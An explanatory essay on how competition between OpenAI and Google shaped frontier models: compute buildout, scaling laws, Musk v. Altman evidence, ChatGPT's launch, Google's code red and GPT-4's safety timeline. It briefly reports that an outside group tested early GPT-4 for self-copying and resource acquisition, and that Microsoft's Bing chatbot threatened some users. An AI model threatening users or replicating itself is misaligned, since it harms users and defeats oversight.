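# How the rivalry between OpenAI and Google shaped the scale and timing of frontier AI models

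## How a frontier model is made, and where a rival can change the plan

OpenAI and Google are American companies that compete to build the most capable frontier models, which are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Google, whose parent company also owns the London laboratory DeepMind, responded with the Gemini family of models.

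A company that makes a frontier model has to decide how much computing power to buy, how large a training run to attempt, how long to test the result and when to release it. Competition probably speeds up only some of this, because some of these decisions take days to carry out and others take years. A rival's launch this spring cannot alter a power contract that the company signed three years ago.

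### From ordering chips to release

A developer first needs very large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. These limit the size of the training run, the continuous computation that produces a model from data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, notes that a team usually knows how many chips it has and how long it may use them, which determines how much computation the run can use.

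Adding capacity is slow. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus supercomputer, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, considers one to two years more typical. It estimates one to three years for sites above a gigawatt, though it expected Meta's Hyperion cluster to take four or five. The fastest very large projects now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

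Getting electricity to a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. Fortune (2026) reported that American power projects that came online in 2025 had waited a median of five years after requesting a grid connection, while data-centre companies typically ask for power within two. According to figures collected by Quartz (2026), new transmission lines need five to ten years and large transformers take an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery. The wait for a gas turbine has stretched to as much as seven years. Delay is expensive whether or not a rival is ahead. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* puts the cost of a one-year delay at more than $500 million over the life of an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre. A developer in a hurry can instead rent capacity that another company has built. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, for example, rents part of its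 capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Once a company has the chips, its researchers run experiments. They train small models to see which ideas work, generate artificial training data, and train some models that the company never releases. This stage has no natural end, and it uses most of the money. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found that final runs made up 23 and 12 percent of this spending. The split in actual computation could be less lopsided, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

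The run then begins with pre-training, usually its largest stage, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Large runs around 2024 often lasted up to three months. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at roughly nine months, around 2027. The reasoning goes back to *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which argued that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips and better methods. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of *L* years must start *L* years earlier, with the technology available then. If technology improves at a continuous yearly rate *g*, the useful training achieved is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest at *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve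 threefold and chips deliver 1.35 times more per dollar, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Any company that cares about the date faces this limit, with or without a competitor.

The length of a training run is hard to change once it has begun. Developers make gradually smaller adjustments to the model as training proceeds, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that results are best when this schedule matches the amount of data. A company that stops early to meet a deadline therefore gets a worse model than if it had planned a shorter run from the start. Adding chips midway is more feasible, and Epoch AI thinks it can be done with some engineering effort.

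Post-training shapes how the model behaves and reasons. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that score well. Developers seldom publish how long post-training takes, but weeks to months is a fair guess. They can repeat it on the same pre-trained model to produce an improved version without another large pre-training run.

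Safety evaluation, the testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, overlaps with post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. That seems long compared with the usual gap between the end of training and a public announcement, which Epoch AI describes as weeks or months. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources, but it never had access to the final version. The last step, release, mostly involves choosing a date, a price and a first group of users.

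The table shows how long a company needs to change each of these decisions. The shorter times are rough estimates based on the order in which the work is done.

| Decision | Time a change takes |
|---|---|
| Build a new data centre and its power supply | One to five years, more if it needs a new transmission line |
| Rent capacity that already exists | Weeks to months, if any is free |
| Size and design of the pre-training run | Months of preparation; little room once it has started |
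| Another round of post-training | Weeks to months |
| Length and depth of safety evaluation | Days to weeks |
| Release date, price, who gets access | Days |

A rival's surprise launch can immediately affect the stages in the lower rows. It also affects the stage in the top row, but the effect shows only years later, when the new site opens. If one company releases a much larger model three weeks after its rival's launch, that launch may have hurried the release but came too late to determine the model's size.

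### What a larger run buys

Size matters in this rivalry because researchers can forecast roughly what it will bring. A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly at OpenAI, and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or computation. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. Theirs for the number of parameters, *N*, when data is plentiful, is

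L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), which is 0.95. For computation the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the computation, well spent, leaves about 89 percent of the loss. The returns are steady and they diminish; each further step of the same size costs ten times as much as the last. OpenAI went on to build its strategy on this regularity.

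A company with more computing power must still divide it between a bigger model and more data. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's final training, follows a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting. To process one token the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter costs about twice as much again, hence four more. For GPT-3, the model OpenAI described in 2020, the sum is

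6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

and the paper itself, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 3.14 × 10^23, from a slightly more exact count of parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any new computing power should go into a bigger model: for ten times the budget, 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they fixed the budget, varied the size of the model and looked for the lowest loss. In another, they fitted the formula

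L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never wholly predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little data. All three methods roughly agreed that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the earlier experiments, which had used one training schedule for every run, making models on short runs look worse than they needed to, and had relied mostly on much smaller models.

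DeepMind tested the prediction with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla used nearly twice the training compute of GPT-3, though it was well under half the size. It was trained on twenty tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, is a more telling comparison because it had the same compute budget as Chinchilla. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Only these two runs tested the scaling law at full scale, which is thin support for a rule meant to guide much larger runs. Others have since also found that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion, although *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt,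 cites evidence that the best ratio shifts with the quality of the data.

The rule of six needs care with newer models. Many route each token through only part of the model, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the parameters active for each token. Trinity Large, one of its examples, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token; counting all of them would overstate its training compute by about thirty times. Reinforcement learning also needs a separate calculation, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), because the model has to generate long answers before anyone can score them.

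Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a scaling law to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. A company can therefore estimate the return on a larger run before it commits most of the money, whereas a new research idea may come to nothing. This makes a larger run a plausible response to a rival, and because both companies can see the same scaling curves, each can expect the other to choose it.

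The answer is not always a good one, because customers do not pay for low loss and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the "race to train larger and larger models" had produced models much worse than the same computing power could have produced. They estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed at least twelve times as much data. If they are right, competition over parameter count, a visible number, had drawn effort towards the wrong quantity. However, they did not study why companies chose those sizes, and the earlier scaling law had also favoured large models.

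### How a rival acts on a developer

A rival with a better or cheaper model may take a developer's customers and reduce its revenue. The developer can respond quickly by changing prices, access or post-training, or slowly by building capacity. If a laboratory seems to be falling behind, rivals may also draw away the investors it needs to fund its next data centre and the staff who know how to run it. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions between companies with much computing power and those with less, taking ideas with them.

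Once one company has shown that a method works, its rivals can concentrate their effort on it, even without knowing the details. Denain and Wu suggest that followers should therefore spend a larger share on final training runs and less on exploration. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle much. Learning from a rival's success can make a follower's model cheaper, so rivalry may not always push spending up. It also gives the leader a reason for secrecy. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape", along with safety, when it withheld GPT-4's size and training compute.

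A company that expects a rival to launch next week may also bring its own launch forward, and the time has to come from the late stages of development, which include safety evaluation. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in general terms in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that racing creates pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing. The argument is reasonable, but showing that this happened with a particular launch requires specific evidence, such as a test that the company shortened and a stated reason for shortening it.

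These decisions can also have explanations other than rivalry. A company may release a model because the model is ready. It may buy chips because it can't meet customer demand, which is how Epoch AI explains Anthropic's search for computing power. A late chip delivery can delay a training run, and the arrival of a new generation of chips can prompt several runs at once. A company that needs to raise money has a reason to announce something impressive, even if no competitor is close. OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before, is consistent with rivalry and with all of these other explanations.

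### What counts as evidence

Since motives are at issue, much depends on who recorded them, and when. From strongest to weakest, the evidence about OpenAI and Google comes in five kinds:

1. The companies' own documents. An internal message from before a decision is best, because its author did not yet know how things would turn out. Published reports are weaker on motive, since a company writes them with readers in mind, but they are good evidence of what it did and of the reasons it was willing to give.
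2. Sworn testimony. Witnesses risk punishment for lying and lawyers can question them, but they testify years later and often have a stake in the outcome.
3. Anonymous reports in the press. A careful journalist may have several sources and may have seen documents. Readers cannot check either.
4. Allegations in lawsuits. One side writes them in order to win, and a court may never test them. Where a complaint quotes an internal document, the document deserves its own weight.
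5. Coincidence of dates.

The last is the most tempting, because launches are public and two in the same week look like a reply, but such timing can be coincidence. If two companies each make six notable launches a year on unrelated dates, any given launch has about an 11 percent chance of falling within three days of one by the other company, and such pairs occur about twice every three years. With twelve launches each, they occur two or three times a year. Launches may also fall close together because both companies were waiting for similar chips, or aiming at the same season of conferences and business budgets.

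Even where one launch did affect the other, the influence may have been small. A company might hold a finished model for two weeks, then release it on the day that would most hurt a competitor. The rivalry would then have changed only the release date, not the model's size or the length of its testing. To show a larger influence, one would want the company's schedules from before and after the rival's announcement, ideally with a message explaining the change.

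## OpenAI's founding against Google and its bet on scale, 2015 to 2020

OpenAI's first major decision was what kind of laboratory to be and how to fund it. The founders' private messages about this are public because of a lawsuit by one of them, Elon Musk. He started OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, who was running the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time; Greg Brockman, an engineer; Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who left Google to join; and several others. Musk left in 2018, founded the competitor xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own gain.

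The case, Musk v. Altman, came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict as her own (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). California law allows three years for a claim over a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so the verdict settles nothing about the founders' motives, for which the exhibits are better evidence.

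Musk looks better if he created OpenAI as a charity to protect the public from Google, while the company benefits from an account in which all the founders, including Musk, saw that they needed investors to keep up. OpenAI selected and redacted the emails it published (OpenAI, 2024), and Brockman, who testified at length about these years, holds a stake worth about $30 billion. But the two sides mostly agree about Google, and their messages from the time support what they say.

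### A counterweight to DeepMind

Google had bought DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reproduces part of a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June Altman proposed creating the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, and using it for "individual empowerment", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. Five governors would decide how to use the technology where the public good was unclear, and the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

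In November Musk suggested the name Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's wish to keep control of AI for itself. He testified at the trial that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). He also testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). That quarrel may well have moved Musk, but Altman's emails show that Altman had his own reasons.

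The June plan was for a small research group, and Field's summary of it mentions no large computers, so it was not yet a bet on scale. The rivalry did inflate the public announcement. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them that this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google or Facebook were spending and that they should say $1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Donations fell far short of $1 billion. OpenAI says that as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that trial documents put Musk's share at $38,191,066.

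In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI, which OpenAI's founders were promoting in interviews, was no panacea. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Musk grew more anxious that year and told Sutskever that their rivals were playing the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, while OpenAI was playing the Puppy Bowl, a television parody with puppies. By December he was telling associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI's non-profit structure might have been a mistake because it left people with less urgency than those at DeepMind.

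### From computing power to a company

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that massive computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". In June 2017 he wrote that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

He gave a technical reason. AI researchers rely on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. For years a laboratory with a large cluster could run many experiments side by side but could not finish one large experiment much sooner, so an academic group could compete with Google. Then several teams worked out how to split a single training run across hundreds of chips. In the most common method, each chip processes its own share of the data, and the chips repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model. Facebook had trained an image model on 256 GPUs with almost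 no loss of efficiency. Sutskever concluded that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times as large to compete.

OpenAI was running into the same limit. One team was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 by having it play against itself. Each experiment used over a thousand processor cores, even for a simplified game between two players. The full game, with five players on each side, would need experiments at least ten times as large.

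In July Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Brain would still have had twenty times as many. In the longer run he thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Sutskever was guessing at his rivals' resources, and he was writing to a donor, so he had some reason to make the gap look wide. But a charity with this level of donations could not have afforded to close even a much smaller gap.

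On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's program beat leading players at the two-player game, and Musk called the result "the triggering event" for the next step. The founders broadly agreed that they needed a company people could invest in, but they disagreed over who would control it. Sutskever and Brockman proposed an ownership table that gave Musk 51.2 percent and the other three 11.01 percent each. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors to the others' three. Meanwhile, he had his money manager withhold his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

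On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the arrangement could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, said they feared it too, and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. The founders had wanted investors because they feared that Google might put one person in charge of AGI, and the same fear led them to refuse their richest investor.

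Musk still lacked confidence in OpenAI in January 2018, when he wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed attaching it to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Tesla, agreed. Karpathy added that a laboratory too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing its work, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. The others declined to join Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote that without dramatic change OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins* prints the fuller exchange, in which Altman answered that he saw a credible path to the capital but that OpenAI was "not executing nearly fast enough".

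That path was OpenAI LP, a for-profit arm that the company announced in March 2019. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board stayed in charge. A draft term sheet from August 2018 advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the company might never make a profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI had been renting computers from Google, the company it was founded to counter, but in December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft.

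Microsoft was also worried about Google. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified that Google's advances in chips and AI seemed to be leaving Microsoft and others behind, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Internal emails show that Microsoft was also motivated by the fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon's cloud business, and that Scott doubted a breakthrough in AGI was near. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them. He was defending an unpopular licensing deal, so he had reason to stress OpenAI's need for money, but his claim is consistent with what the founders had been telling one another since 2017.

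### The promise to stop competing

The founders knew that a race could be dangerous. In a January 2018 email, Brockman argued for custom chips and a massive data centre, but also wrote that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". At Musk's farewell meeting in February, Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected that racing towards AGI was unsafe. He later testified that Musk called him a jackass. Brockman recalled Musk telling the staff that catching up mattered most. Around the same time, Shivon Zilis, who advised both Musk and OpenAI, texted Musk to urge him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, but Musk doubted that he could.

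OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, warns that late-stage AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But the Charter also says that OpenAI must itself be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough, and that it expects to need substantial resources.

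The two commitments can be consistent, since a laboratory could compete hard while AGI is distant and give way once a trustworthy rival is close to building it. But competing early may bring AGI closer, because rivals who see OpenAI advance have a reason to hurry. It also leaves OpenAI with investors and staff who would lose a great deal if it gave way. The 2018 term sheet addressed part of this problem by ranking the mission above profit.

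OpenAI also kept the right to judge whether a rival qualified. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, whose leader Brockman and Sutskever had described seven months earlier as a possible dictator. If OpenAI still distrusted DeepMind when AGI was near, the Charter would give it no reason to stop and perhaps a stronger reason to win. The promise bound only OpenAI, so it was not a common rule, meaning a limit on the pace of development that binds all competing developers at once. It did give outsiders and employees a public standard for judging OpenAI. But by 2020 OpenAI had not declared any project close enough to trigger the promise, and there is no sign that it had slowed any decision.

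### One line of models

OpenAI decided that it needed large computers before it decided what to do with them. In January 2018, Brockman's "credible path" in software was still self-play, the method used in the Dota program. That December, Altman updated Musk on Dota, a robot hand and simulated agents working together, and included a couple of sentences on fast progress in language.

That progress relied on a Google invention. In 2017 a team largely from Google described the Transformer, a neural network design, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language models usually read a text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the last. A Transformer compares each token with others in the passage and gives the most weight to the relevant ones. During training it can do this for all positions in the passage at once, so the work can be spread across many chips. OpenAI used the design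 for its GPT models.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 13 times |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 117 times |

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the text of about eight million web pages. The model could then answer some questions and produce rough summaries without being trained for any particular task. Its developers reported that even the largest version had not fully fitted its training text, which suggested that a bigger model would do better. In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers published scaling laws that made such predictions more exact. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, and its larger versions were generally better at this. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, so the money raised in 2019 led directly to the larger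 model.

OpenAI could not have afforded many runs of this size. In 2017 it had 55 employees and, by Sutskever's estimate, well under a hundredth of Google Brain's chips. He was already arguing for fewer, larger experiments. The company also had to impress the people who might fund the next run, and Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed began with the best AI results each year. A series of models that visibly improved with size helped it impress them. Each new model could also reuse much of the previous one's method and software, whereas progress on a robot hand did little to improve a language model.

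Google had more computing power than OpenAI but also more uses for it. Brain and DeepMind were separate laboratories with their own projects. Sutskever had heard that DeepMind had to rent 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and that heavy use at Brain reduced everyone's quotas at DeepMind. A company with many chips may still have few free for any one model. Google's researchers used the Transformer for translation and then for BERT, a 2018 model that helped its search engine interpret queries. Their interest in size was clear from T5, a 2019 model with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. But Google did not put its largest effort behind one general text model, and it did not release its chatbots. Spreading the work was reasonable for a business that earned its money from search and did not depend on a single demonstration. This is an inference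 from how Google was organised, because the trial concerned OpenAI's decisions, not Google's budgets.

### Would OpenAI have scaled without Google?

The founders feared Google from the beginning, but in early 2016 Sutskever still ranked computing power below talent, in the same exchange where Musk warned of DeepMind's growing chances. In June 2017 he ranked it first, though the fear was much the same. By then researchers could use a large cluster for a single experiment, and OpenAI was seeing from its work on Dota what this could do. The research results therefore explain his change of mind better than the rivalry does.

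Other laboratories were moving in the same direction. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that errors fell predictably as they added training data. Google built T5, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters. None of these groups had been founded to stop Google, which makes it hard to believe that large language models would not have been developed without OpenAI's fear of Google. But these groups had competitors too, so their example cannot show how the research would have progressed without competition.

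Musk also complicates the simple version of the claim. He was the most frightened of the founders, and his fear led him to conclude that OpenAI was hopeless and to take his money elsewhere. Altman and Brockman stayed and looked for billions of dollars, partly because their own results led them to believe that a larger OpenAI could catch up.

However, OpenAI also needed money to train GPT-3. The founders gave up a pure charity for a company with investors, and in their messages they repeatedly justified this by how far they were behind Google. Microsoft had a similar worry about Google when it supplied the money. If Google had not been ahead, OpenAI might have stayed a charity for longer and trained its models with whatever money it could raise. It would probably still have tried larger language models, but a 117-fold increase in model size in fifteen months seems much less likely. Google's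 published research also influenced OpenAI's direction. Some of the research that persuaded Sutskever came from competitors, including Google's use of a hundred times the usual computing power to design one image classifier, and OpenAI's language models depended on Google's Transformer.

Most of the published exhibits from these years are messages to or from Musk, who left before OpenAI released the first GPT model. They document the search for money in detail, but none made public by the end of April 2026 shows anyone choosing 175 billion parameters, the decision that matters most for scale, or giving Google as the reason.

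## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's code red, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the report on tests and risks published with the model. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months and meanwhile launched ChatGPT on an older model. Google also had language models that it had not released to the public. Each company had to decide whether to release a finished model or hold it, and a rival's launch can change that decision within days.

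| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI begins recruiting outside experts to test it |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's management declares a code red |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces a chatbot for its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
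| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November

OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a model that other companies could already use in their own software. The main novelty was a free web page where anyone could talk to it. Fortune recounted that Altman announced ChatGPT in a tweet with a sign-up link.

In June 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had hurried the launch of ChatGPT because it expected a rival chatbot from Anthropic, a company started by former OpenAI staff, rather than from Google. According to the article, which Inside Retail republished, some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" in 2022 while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. Four unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022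 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, which left them about two weeks.

The agreement among four sources makes the account more credible, and the dates fit. But the sources are anonymous and spoke more than three years after the event, and Reuters cites no internal message from November 2022. Reuters also published the story while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public first, which may have affected how the sources remembered the earlier contest.

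An older press account, which Willison (2025) quotes, gives different reasons. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to concentrate on tools for particular fields. It changed its mind in November because those tools had not caught on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI products. Both accounts could be true, since the failure of the other tools would explain why OpenAI went back to a chatbot, and the rumour would explain the deadline. It's plausible, perhaps even likely, that Anthropic's work hurried ChatGPT's release, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

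If the Reuters account is right, competition brought the launch forward by about three and a half months but did not affect the size of the model, which already existed. Anthropic later said that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and kept it from the public to do safety research. A rumour about Claude apparently still prompted OpenAI to launch sooner, which suggests that holding a model back may do little to ease competition.

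### Why Google had waited

Google had presented its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021. LaMDA became famous in the summer of 2022 when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient, which it was not. Google also had PaLM, a general language model that it described in April 2022, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. The rule of six gives its training compute:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

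That is about eight times as much as GPT-3. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI listed scores on the English version of the MMLU exam of 69.3 percent for PaLM, 70.1 percent for GPT-3.5 and 85.5 percent for GPT-4. Google therefore already had a model that did about as well on exam questions as the one behind ChatGPT. But OpenAI had done a lot of post-training to make its model pleasant to talk to, which a good exam score doesn't guarantee.

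Google's executives said they were cautious because of the risk of errors. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company was losing its edge. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from giving wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to CNBC. Gizmodo reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, made the same argument. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes James Manyika, a senior vice president, speaking publicly that month of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

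Google also had a commercial reason to wait because, unlike OpenAI, it had advertising income to protect. Grant and Metz noted in The New York Times in December 2022 that advertising had brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue in 2021. A search page shows advertisements beside a list of links, but a user who is satisfied with a chatbot's single answer has less reason to click on anything.

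It is hard to know whether the worry about errors or the threat to advertising mattered more. The executives who cited caution were speaking after ChatGPT's success, to an audience that wanted to know why Google had been beaten, and that explanation flattered the company. The advertising argument comes mainly from outsiders, including Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee whose start-up was building similar search technology, but Google's managers were unlikely to volunteer it. Still, the worry about errors was reasonable, since these models mix invented facts with true ones, and many more people relied on Google for facts than on OpenAI.

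### What the code red changed

A code red is an internal emergency order that moves staff and resources to one product. Grant and Metz based their account of Google's code red on a memo and an audio recording from inside the company. Pichai had joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and redirected the work of numerous groups. Teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments would help develop and release new AI products until a conference expected in May. Trust and Safety normally works to prevent harm to users. Moving its staff into product development could have made the products safer or left fewer people to judge them independently.

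Pichai also brought back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*, which summarises a Times report of January 2023. The newspaper had seen a slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year and a version of the search engine with chatbot features. The slides also described a "Green Lane" that would push the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve products faster. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

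These slides are the best evidence from this period that a competitor's launch changed how Google reviewed its products. Google wrote them at the time, for its own use, and they directly concern the review process. But the public has seen only the parts that journalists chose to report, so it isn't clear how many products took the faster route or whether anyone skipped a test.

Later reports make stronger claims on weaker evidence. According to The Internet Patrol, Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment, and January's layoffs removed at least three people from the responsible AI team, including its head of governance. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, a single anonymous former employee says that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to test their work. The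 weakness this person describes came from how Google divided responsibility between departments, so it may well have existed before the code red.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot. One of Google's promotional examples showed a Bard answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken them in 2004. On 8 February, as news of the error spread, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7 percent, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Investors had also just seen Microsoft's presentation, so the error probably accounts for only part of the fall. Mollman (2023) described the demonstration as "demoralizing" for Google's staff, who questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead about it at a meeting in early March.

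Competition seems to have hurried Bard's announcement more than its release. Anyone could have caught the mistake with a web search, which suggests haste. But the mistake doesn't show that Google shortened Bard's safety testing, because it was in an advertisement and the public could not use Bard for another six weeks.

Microsoft moved faster, but some early users reported that the Bing chatbot threatened them or said it loved them. Within two weeks Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In March it confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so members of the public had been using a version of the model for about five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the risks.

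### The acceleration forecast

In that account, OpenAI wrote that it worried about "racing dynamics" that could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make powerful AI arrive sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for the six months of safety work before the launch.

Some early readers quoted a version of the card that had eight months instead of six. The current text has six, both in OpenAI's own copy and in the March 2024 edition of the technical report, and OpenAI adds in a footnote that some safety work had begun earlier on unfinished versions of the model. In the card, OpenAI doesn't explain the change. It started preparing for deployment in early August, about seven months before the March launch.

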